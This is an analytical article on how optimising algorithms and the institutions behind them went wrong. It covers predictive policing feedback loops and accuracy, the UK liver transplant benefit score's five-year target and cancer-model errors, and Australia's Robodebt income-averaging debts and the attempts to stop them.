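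To model the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and those extra crimes went into the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted and other squares grew much wider than in the original forecasts. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in a real city.

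Critics objected that PredPol forecasts property crime rather than drug crime, and that it uses crime reports rather than arrests. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), gives the researchers' reply. Their data included incidents that had not led to an arrest. They chose drug crime because they could compare police records with a health survey, and their second simulation doesn't depend on the survey being accurate. This reply defends the mechanism adequately, but if patrols rarely come across burglaries, the extra 20% might be closer to zero for the crimes PredPol was sold to predict. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, pointed out that the study did not use forecasts that any department had received.

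### The Los Angeles trials

The best evidence from real patrols comes from a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes on a map, and officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing that there were two kinds. They were trying to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

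Mohler and colleagues report that, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, though the second fall was not statistically significant. In a later paper, two of the trial's researchers and a colleague who had not worked on it concede that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's effect was larger than the analysts'. Several of the trial's researchers had a financial stake in PredPol, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 think-tank review.

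*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between analyst days and algorithm days in the proportions of black, Latino and white people arrested. Total arrests were also about the same, at 5,470 on analyst days and 5,325 on algorithm days after adjusting for unequal numbers of days, but arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days.

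| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the doubling to the larger number of crimes in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in Foothill, which is reasonable evidence that officers did not become quicker to arrest people because an algorithm had picked the street. Still, arrests of black people inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182, and a test of proportions is of little use for assessing that increase. People who live in a box may care more about how many arrests happen there than about the racial mix of those arrested.

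The trial could have missed a feedback loop because the analysts and the algorithm used the same police records. Any bias in those records could affect both maps, and crimes that officers discovered on days when they used the algorithm's map went into the data that both used afterwards. A loop that built up over months would have distorted both arms of the trial, possibly without producing a difference between them.

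A better argument against the loop, from Brantingham and colleagues, is that most place-based systems use crimes that victims report, so any self-reinforcement leads police towards places where people are asking for them. This holds in the urn model if residents report at similar rates everywhere. In US surveys cited in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), victims reported fewer than half of violent and property crimes. Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report than white and richer ones, which would shift patrols towards their neighbourhoods. But one study found that heavier use of force by police in New York neighbourhoods led to fewer calls to the city's help line. If crime reports respond in the same way, patrols would affect them too, and they would no longer be an independent check.

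Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to reported property crime. They say pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests, personal information or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue. On this point, they and the Oakland researchers agree more than the titles of their papers suggest.

### Forecasts that nobody followed in Plainfield

In Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, The Markup could test Geolitica's forecasts with almost no feedback from patrols, because the police hardly used them. Geolitica flagged 23,760 places between 25 February and 18 December 2018. Officers visited 129 of them, and officials said that even those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) excludes the visited places and checks the other 23,631 against crime reports. It counts a forecast as correct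 if a crime of the predicted type took place there during the predicted shift.

Fewer than 100 forecasts were correct, a success rate below 0.5%. The rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random.

A low success rate was unavoidable, though, because Geolitica issued 80 forecasts a day in a city that recorded about one crime a day of the types it was predicting. Even perfect forecasts would have been right little more than 1% of the time unless the boxes overlapped. A more useful measure is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%. If all of a day's boxes for robbery and assault had applied at once, without overlapping, they would have covered about 4% of Plainfield's roughly six square miles, and they contained 14% of those crimes. The burglary boxes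 would have covered about 7% of the city and contained 7% of burglaries. On this rough calculation, the robbery and assault forecasts did clearly better than boxes placed at random, but the burglary forecasts did not.

Officers may also predict crime better than random guessing would. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, and a captain there told The Markup that the department got rid of it because they hardly used it.

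A feedback loop requires officers to follow the forecasts, and in Plainfield they did not. Officers elsewhere may not have followed them closely either. In an earlier analysis of 11 departments, The Markup found that the arrest rate in flagged areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day.

### Which forces have stopped and which have started

Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, banned predictive policing the same year. In Britain, Kent Police cancelled its contract because it had struggled to show a benefit. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023 and its customers moved to SoundThinking, a police technology company that says it did not buy the prediction code. SoundThinking had bought another forecasting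 firm, HunchLab, in 2018, and R Street Institute reports that SoundThinking now includes prediction in a wider set of products.

R Street's review concludes that standalone predictive policing has largely receded. It cites a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no meaningful drop in property crime, and a 2024 systematic review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strongest standard of evidence. Participants in a 2025 National Academies workshop were still asking for rigorous, independent studies.

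Newer programmes often score people instead of places. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that forecast crime by profiling individuals, but Britain is expanding its use of police AI. *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, describes a new national centre for AI in policing and lists predictive analytics among the tools on offer. In the United States, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse people's financial records and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

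The most detailed recent evidence concerns Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and created at least 23 predictive models. Wilding and Burgess's records investigation, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted* (June 2026), found that a burglary model had a precision below 10% for more than three years, meaning fewer than one in ten people it flagged went on to offend. The force says it never deployed that model.

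Two other models scored children's risk of exploitation. According to an independent review, they got noticeably worse when the police stopped using Bristol City Council's data on schooling, housing and other matters and relied on police records alone. Council staff then found that children they considered vulnerable were missing from the results. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that the authorities used these tools for years before quietly decommissioning them. The reviewers could not find the source code, and neither authority seems to have kept a record of why the council had stopped using the models by June 2023.

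The force still scores likely offenders. In audit data from July 2025, the model behind its Offender Management App identified one in three of the people who went on to offend, and three in four of those it flagged did offend. These figures presumably count only offences that the police know about. If officers watch flagged people more closely, they will record more of those people's offences, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Wilding and Burgess report that the force is looking for an independent party to review its models.

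## The algorithm that ranks patients for liver transplants in the United Kingdom

Since 20 March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has ranked most adults on the UK waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer each would live with a particular liver than without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, built the score from past patients' records and runs the scheme. When a liver is offered for a named patient, a surgeon has much less freedom to give it to someone else than police officers in Plainfield had to ignore their patrol map, which they did. The optimising system here consists of the statistical formula and the officials and doctors who set its aims and act on its ranking.

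Under the old arrangement, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. Doctors measured need with the UKELD score, a simple formula based on blood tests. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the new scheme came from a working group that started in November 2013. The group was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by benefit. In its public summary, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant says it expects more years of life from donated livers as well as fewer deaths on the list. These aims usually favour the same patient, but they can conflict when one patient is much older than another.

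### Two predictions for each patient

The score applies mainly to livers from donors who have died by brain-stem criteria. The most urgent patients come first. If none of them takes the liver, a program makes two predictions for each adult whose blood group and weight are suitable. M2 is how many days of the next five years the patient can expect to live with this liver. M1 is how many of those days the patient can expect to live without a transplant. The score is the difference:

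TBS = M2 − M1

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The hospital has 45 minutes to reply, and if it declines, the offer passes to the next patient. The predictions use 28 variables about the donor and the recipient, according to *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, an essay by Narayanan, Wang and two other researchers who study automated decisions.

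Both predictions come from Cox regression, a standard method in medical statistics. It starts with a survival curve, which gives the share of typical patients still alive after each day, and then multiplies the risk of death by a fixed factor, called the hazard ratio, for each characteristic. A hazard ratio of 2 doubles the risk at every point in time.

M1 is the harder of the two to estimate, because the sickest patients tended to get a transplant, so nobody could observe how long they would have lived without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, describes how the calculation corrects for this by giving more weight to patients who were still waiting but resembled those who got a transplant. Few people are still waiting after two years, though, so the predictions for years three to five are based on very little data. When the statisticians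 updated the models, they replaced the measured survival curve with one estimated from other registries and known data.

### Five years in place of a lifetime

Suppose that a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old could both use the same liver. The figures below are invented.

| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, with the transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Next five years, without it | 3.0 | 2.0 |
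| Gain that the score counts | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Whole life, with the transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Whole life, without it | 4 | 2.5 |
| Gain over a whole life | 26 | 9.5 |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain nearly three times as many extra years from it. The younger patient is likely to survive longer without a transplant, which lowers their score, and the algorithm doesn't count the decades that would have made up for this because they fall outside the five-year limit.

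The limit also makes the score mostly a measure of need. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant. If the deaths were spread evenly over that period, the average patient would live 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 2.5 = 4.6 of the five years, and somewhat less if most deaths came early. Narayanan and colleagues give a figure of about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. Because M2 is nearly the same for everyone, ranking people by M2 − M1 gives almost the same order as ranking them by M1, with the shortest survival first. The prediction of survival after a transplant, which was supposed to be the main improvement over the old system, therefore hardly affects the order.

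The developers chose the five-year limit because they had no data from longer follow-up. A patient group objected through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", and that a younger person who dies loses more expected years of life. The developers kept the limit when they launched the scheme and again when they revised it in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect was.

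They call this a target-construct mismatch. The target is what a model predicts, here survival within five years, and the construct is what people want to know, here the years of life a transplant would add. The mismatch was there on the first day and doesn't require the gaming or extreme optimisation associated with Goodhart's law. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes it as one of several recurring flaws and argues that institutions should often reject the use of predictions to make decisions about people. The researchers are less categorical about livers because organs are scarce, somebody has to rank the patients quickly, and they think it plausible that health is much easier to predict than crime.

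Public discussion of the score focused on its inputs, which NHS Blood and Transplant listed prominently. Removing age from the inputs would not correct the score's target. Two patients with the same blood results might then receive equal scores, but the extra decades the younger one could expect to live would still not count.

Narayanan and colleagues cite an earlier US case, a score that selected patients for extra medical care, described in a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. The score used a patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for how ill the patient was. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

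Counting whole lifetimes would also be a moral choice. It would put most patients over 60 near the bottom of the list, and some would die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues worry that automation favours whatever is easy to add up, such as years of life, over considerations that are hard to quantify, such as many people's feeling that someone born with a liver disease has a stronger claim than someone who drank heavily. A reader of the essay replied that the old rule was also a statistical formula and that any shortage needs some rule. That is true, but a committee can still ask the public which aim it prefers before it picks the one it has data for.

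### Equally ill patients, different scores

A modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* in May 2024 measured the effect of age by calculating what the algorithm would predict for each age group. It combined representative synthetic data with records from 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list, which usually requires a UKELD of at least 49.

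| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| UKELD (severity of disease) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant, days | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, days | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The groups were equally ill by UKELD and by the scores used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries of continental Europe, but the older group's benefit score was nearly twice as high. The groups' predicted survival differed by 598 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one. So nearly all of the difference in benefit comes from M1, as one would expect if the score mostly measures need.

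An older patient with a UKELD below 49, normally too healthy to be listed, could score high enough to be likely to get an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The modelling suggests that this was only a slight exaggeration.

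The study can't show how many younger people died as a result, because it modelled scores at one unit and did not track actual offers. It also doesn't establish whether the prediction for older patients is right. Older people with the same blood results may well die sooner, but waiting-list data that end after about two years are weak evidence for a threefold difference in survival.

### Cancer patients with better predicted survival

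Liver cancer can threaten a patient's life while the liver still works fairly well. Bilirubin is a blood marker that rises as the liver fails. In the records behind the original models, its median level was 21 micromoles per litre for patients with cancer and 57 for the others. The statisticians fitted separate models to the two groups. They modelled survival on the waiting list using records of 3,859 patients without cancer, starting in 2006, and 660 with cancer, starting in 2009, when hospitals began to report tumour measurements fully.

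In a letter to *The Lancet* in March 2023, Attia, Rowe and colleagues reported that the algorithm predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list lowers a patient's score. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years, excluding the period when it was suspended during the pandemic.

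A single model of all the patients would have included a hazard ratio for cancer, and a doctor who saw that cancer seemed to lower the risk of death would probably have objected. Two separate models have no such ratio. Each can look sensible by itself, and the absurd result appears only when someone runs the same patient through both. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the two groups differed in ways the models did not record, so the cancer patients may have been healthier in other respects.

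The 2021 methods paper describes another likely contributor to the problem. Each model had a factor for the year in which a patient joined the list, because death rates had varied from year to year. The models had no estimates for years after 2012, so the program treated patients who joined later as if they had joined in the first year of the data. In the model for patients without cancer, this was 2006, the most dangerous of the seven years, and the risk in the other years ranged from 21% to 80% of the 2006 level. In the cancer model it was 2009, one of the two safest years, and the estimated risk was about twice as high in 2010 and two and a half times as high in 2011. The choice of year would therefore have made patients without cancer look more urgent and cancer patients less urgent. The yearly estimates for cancer are very imprecise, and the paper doesn't name the choice of year as the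 cause, but NHS Blood and Transplant found that the baseline survival curve varied greatly with the year chosen. It decided to use the latest group of years for both models.

Two published replies to the letter defended the score, according to the reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay. Raj and colleagues pointed out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and may do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Qu and Schmelzle noted that MELD, the alternative favoured by the critics, also has problems with cancer patients. Raj and colleagues' point could justify giving some cancer patients a low score through M2, because they would gain less from a transplant, but it doesn't explain why cancer should lengthen a patient's life without one.

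The update came into use on 4 October 2022. In the revised model for patients without cancer, people in hospital had about half the risk of death of otherwise similar people at home (a hazard ratio of 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.97). This would have moved hospital patients down the ranking, which is presumably why NHS Blood and Transplant set the hospital factor to zero on 23 May 2023. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar case from decades ago, in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had done well because hospitals sent them to intensive care, and the researchers noticed this before anyone used the model.

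### Whether fewer people died

Allen, Taylor and colleagues give the developers' defence in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built the two models from registry data, then simulated how livers would have been allocated in a separate group of patients under M1 alone, M2 alone and the combined score. In the simulation, the combined score led to the fewest waiting-list deaths and the most years of life. Such a simulation has to predict what would have happened to patients who got a different liver or none, so it can't easily reveal a mistake in the survival predictions.

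Allen and colleagues also compared real outcomes and found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) allows a longer comparison. The percentages below combine its yearly counts for adults one year after they joined the list.

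| Outcome after one year | Joined 2014–2017 | Joined 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Died, or left the list because their condition got worse | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Had a transplant | 67.4% | 64.0% |
| Still waiting | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Left the list for other reasons | 4.6% | 5.1% |

Fewer people died or became too ill for a transplant, although a smaller share received one within the year. This supports the claim that the scheme is better at finding patients who can't wait. The review also found no significant change in survival 90 days or one year after a transplant.

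The published defence covers the scheme's first two years, which were its best. Among patients who joined the waiting list then, 9.0% had died or become too ill after two years, compared with 12.9% before the scheme. Among those who joined between March 2021 and September 2023, the figure was 11.8%. Transplants had become scarcer relative to the number of people waiting, so keeping the rate slightly below the old level may still be an achievement, but the benefit is much less certain than it looked in 2020.

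A comparison of results before and after the scheme began also cannot isolate the effect of the score, because national sharing replaced regional sharing on the same day. That change by itself would have helped very sick patients in regions short of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the gain came from national sharing, from better measurement of need, or from both. A trial could have compared the new score with UKELD under national sharing.

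According to the Edinburgh modelling study, the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out death rates across the age range. Anyone who wanted patients of all ages to have an equal chance of surviving the wait would consider this a success. The patient group of 2015 wanted the scheme to count the years of life a young person could lose, and by that standard it had departed from its purpose before it started. The official aims included both reducing deaths and maximising years of life, so NHS Blood and Transplant could cite the fall in deaths without showing that it had maximised years of life.

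### A fixed list and the ways around it

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions including cystic fibrosis, found out about the transplant score by accident. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of a November 2023 Financial Times investigation, her liver doctors knew little about it, and the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand an explanation. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal it. She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how the result changed with age. She didn't need to understand the regression to do this, which counts against the idea that such systems are too complicated for the people they affect.

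The current policy says mechanisms exist for exceptional cases its rules don't cover. A national panel also hears appeals, but its approval doesn't move a patient up the list. When a centre receives an offer for a named patient, it can accept the liver only for that patient.

Doctors have more freedom to choose who receives a liver donated after circulatory death, when the donor is declared dead because the heart has stopped. These livers go to a nearby centre, which can give them to any of its patients. They made up 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first ninety months, while about 2,400 transplants went to patients named by the scored list. *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement by the patient charity PSC Support, calls the centres' freedom a lifeline. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in a patient's twenties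 or thirties. But these livers carry roughly twice the risk of graft failure, so a younger patient who bypasses the score this way takes on more risk.

NHS Blood and Transplant can fix ordinary bugs in the scheme quickly. On 11 September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared on the liver list, and the organisation removed the change eight days later. The cancer problem took much longer to fix. The committee that monitors the scheme had raised concerns by November 2019, when the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a working group, but the new estimates came into use almost three years later. The working group ran 14 simulations in that time, and such care is reasonable when a mistake could send livers to the wrong people, but the old ranking stayed in use throughout. No software prevented a faster change, so this was institutional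 resistance to direction, though milder than disregarding warnings altogether.

In March 2025 British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a formal review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. Seven patient organisations responded jointly in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked whether the cancer correction had worked and called for the five-year limit and the weight on age to be reconsidered. They also wanted the scheme to consider quality of life, which a count of days alive leaves out. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

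Judging by PSC Support's response, the review's draft recommendations largely addressed these complaints. They were to stop using unadjusted age in the score, let patients appeal against their priority, and provide a public tool for calculating scores. They also included a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. If NHS Blood and Transplant adopts a need-based score, its official aim will be closer to what the benefit score mostly measured.

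Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, and Mumford heads transplant statistics at NHS Blood and Transplant. The organisation's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that its statisticians were still working out the effects of the recommendations in November 2025. PSC Support had asked for centres to keep their freedom over livers from circulatory-death donors until the new system had proved fair. It noted that some changes to the scheme agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

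## Robodebt and the pursuit of a savings target

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed it money, often wrongly. The central step of the scheme, known as Robodebt, was a single arithmetic division. The optimiser was the Department of Human Services, which paid out benefits. It had promised large savings in the national budget, and it applied the division to as many people as it could to deliver them. Unlike doctors in the UK liver scheme, who had no override, Australian officials could have cancelled any debt or stopped the whole scheme, but they took nearly five years to do so after the first legal warning.

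### One year's pay, divided by 26

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Human Services. The tax office recorded what each employer had paid a person over a whole financial year. The scheme compared the two records. If the tax record showed more income than the person had reported, the department sent a letter asking them to explain the difference. The reviews went back to the financial year 2010–11, so some people had to find payslips several years old.

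If the person didn't reply, or the reply didn't settle the matter, the department spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and demanded the difference, sometimes with a 10% penalty. The person had to show that they hadn't earned the money while on benefits, instead of the department having to show that they had.

Suppose a benefit pays $400 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 without losing any of it, and each further dollar reduces the payment by 50 cents. (These rules are invented, and dollars are Australian until the discussion of the United States.) A student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims the benefit for the other half. The tax record shows $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing. On an income of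 $500, the benefit would be 400 − 0.5 × (500 − 100) = $200. The student was entitled to the full $400 and owes nothing, but the department claims an overpayment of $200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600.

| Person with $13,000 on the tax record | Benefit received | Real debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned $500 every fortnight and reported it | $200 for 26 fortnights | $0 | $0 |
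| Earned $500 every fortnight and reported nothing | $400 for 26 fortnights | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| Earned $1,000 for 13 fortnights, claimed in the other 13 | $400 for 13 fortnights | $0 | $2,600 |

Averaging gives the right answer for steady earners. But the yearly total is the same in all three cases, so averaging can't distinguish the student from the person who hid their income. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are especially disadvantaged because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

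Before the scheme, staff seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which covers the inquiry's findings, Human Services tested the method in 2014 and found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff worked out by hand. The summary doesn't give the size of the differences, so some may have been small. Human Services went ahead anyway. This is close to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the department took a method that suited people with regular pay and applied it to people with irregular pay.

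Officials called averaging a "last resort", but they used it for roughly 52% to 66% of debts between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They also defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics took the remaining 20% as the error rate. But the 80% figure was partly circular, because a person who never replied could receive an averaged debt, which counted towards it, so the real error rate could have been much higher.

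### Savings that were already in the budget

The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, whose staff were under pressure in 2014 to carry out more reviews. It suited Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December and made clear that he wanted savings from welfare. The government put the scheme in its 2015 budget, with a start date of 1 July, before anyone had tested it adequately.

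A pilot in May and June covered 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond to the department, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. This should have raised doubts about a process that assigned debts to people who did not respond. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but she never received it in writing. The online system went live in July 2016, and by December the government was counting on further savings from welfare reviews to help balance its budget. The inquiry concluded that stopping "was never an option" because the department was focused on savings and on meeting its promises.

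The department tried to save money by raising debts. A debt saves money only if the person owes it and collecting it costs less than the amount recovered. The Attorney-General's Department gives the inquiry's totals.

| 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered (estimate) | 406 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971 |
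| Net loss | 565 |

The scheme failed even when judged only by its effect on the budget, because it delivered less than nine cents of each promised dollar and cost $2.39 for every dollar it saved.

Estimates of the number of people affected vary. The Prime Minister of Australia's 2023 statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims. Jones's opinion article *Fearful and forceless* gives a figure of 433,000 people, with $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against them. In 2020, the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging.

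Victims also sued for compensation. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest on money the government should not have taken. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says 54% of recipients got less than $300. The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the inquiry, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million, according to *New robodebt class action settlement* by Services Australia (formerly the Department of Human Services). About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is $3,800 each. Administration and legal costs could bring the second deal to $548.5 million, according to SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action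 settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above $2.4 billion, which presumably includes refunded and cancelled debts.

The worst harm does not appear in the accounts. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts, and the inquiry was confident that there had been others. Each death may have prompted a review of that person's case, but neither department reviewed the scheme in response.

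### Attempts to stop it

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on benefits. Lawyers in one department could therefore object to a plan while officials in the other carried on with it.

| Date | Attempt at correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaged debts may not fit the law | Human Services removes the word "averaging" from the proposal and keeps the method |
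| Early 2016 to January 2017 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor warns her superiors, then the head of the department | The method stays the same |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asks for legal advice | The permanent head stops the request |
| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman investigates | Officials mislead the Ombudsman and then quote the report in the scheme's defence |
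| 8 March 2017 | A tribunal finds averaging unlawful | Human Services neither appeals nor changes course |
| August 2018 | A law firm sends Social Services draft advice on averaging | Officials pay the bill and leave the advice in draft |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton sues | Human Services drops her debt |
| June 2019 | Deanna Amato sues | The government abandons averaged debts in November |

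The first and clearest warning came in advice that the exhibit list in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* dates to 18 December 2014, before the scheme existed. Social Services told Human Services in January 2015 that the plan would need new legislation, and the briefing that Morrison signed in February included this point. The March submission to a cabinet committee omitted averaging and contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed". Following the advice would have meant either putting a new law to a vote in parliament or dropping averaging, and without averaging the government could not have achieved the promised savings.

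Taylor's warnings had to pass through managers whose task was to deliver the savings. She had noticed that staff no longer had the information they needed to investigate discrepancies properly. The head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, received Taylor's concerns by email in January 2017 and, in the inquiry's view, failed to engage with them.

The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the government, had to rely on the departments for documents. Social Services left the 2014 advice out of its first reply. When the Ombudsman's office learned that the law might have needed changing, the department sent that advice with new advice that defended averaging as a last resort. It also wrongly claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 reproduced a letter from the head of Social Services stating that the scheme was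 lawful. Both departments cited the report for years, so the investigation made the scheme harder to stop than it would have been without one.

Tribunal members could cancel a debt in an individual case, and several did. Decisions at this level were not published where the public could readily find them, so other recipients could not easily use them. Human Services could have appealed, which might have produced a public ruling from a higher body, but it chose not to. Terry Carney, who had decided one of these cases, published an article in April 2018 arguing that the debts had no legal proof. The article worried some officials in Social Services enough that they consulted the law firm Clayton Utz.

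Clayton Utz's advice then stayed in draft for more than a year. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* gives this as the most prominent example of a wider habit of leaving legal advice unfinished so that senior officials did not see it. Similarly, Human Services commissioned a report from the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2017 to help repair the scheme, but Campbell decided that they should not finish or deliver it.

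Human Services recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her application to the Federal Court and later dropped the debt, which avoided a ruling. But in March 2019 the government's own solicitors advised that her argument about averaging was likely to succeed and recommended asking a more senior lawyer about the whole scheme. The department took five months to send the question to the Solicitor-General. Amato had sued by then, and in October another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to her claim.

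The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September 2019, but the minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of it until 29 October. On 8 November he told the department to stop using the tax data to raise debts, and on 19 November he announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. The lawsuits probably succeeded where other attempts had failed because the department did not control the timetable. It could cancel one claimant's debt, but the next claimant would bring the same argument, and the department's lawyers would have to answer it in court.

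The resistance was institutional. In 2017 the minister at the time, Alan Tudge, had already made the scheme less automated by adding a manual step before averaging. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, but the scheme continued. Welfare payments did not depend on averaging, and its use as the only basis for a debt ended within two weeks once a minister gave a clear order.

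### The inquiry and the people it criticised

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its report of 7 July 2023. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In her view, its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, when the government could have abandoned it but instead used the media to attack its critics. She also criticised bodies that should have acted as checks, including the Ombudsman's office and the tribunal, for not seriously hindering the scheme.

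The officials who first proposed the scheme said in their defence that averaging had always been used and that they had seen no conflict with the law. Campbell accepted that the cabinet submission was likely to mislead ministers and called her failure to correct it an oversight. The commission did not believe her and found that she had chosen to stay silent. Robert said that ministers had to defend government programmes whether or not they agreed with them. The commission replied that this duty did not extend to statistics he knew could not be right.

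Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he never asked why the need for a new law had disappeared from the proposal. She referred him and five officials to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 it refused to investigate, saying it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. It had to reconsider after the NACC's inspector found that its head should have withdrawn from the matter because of a conflict of interest, as Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals* recounts.

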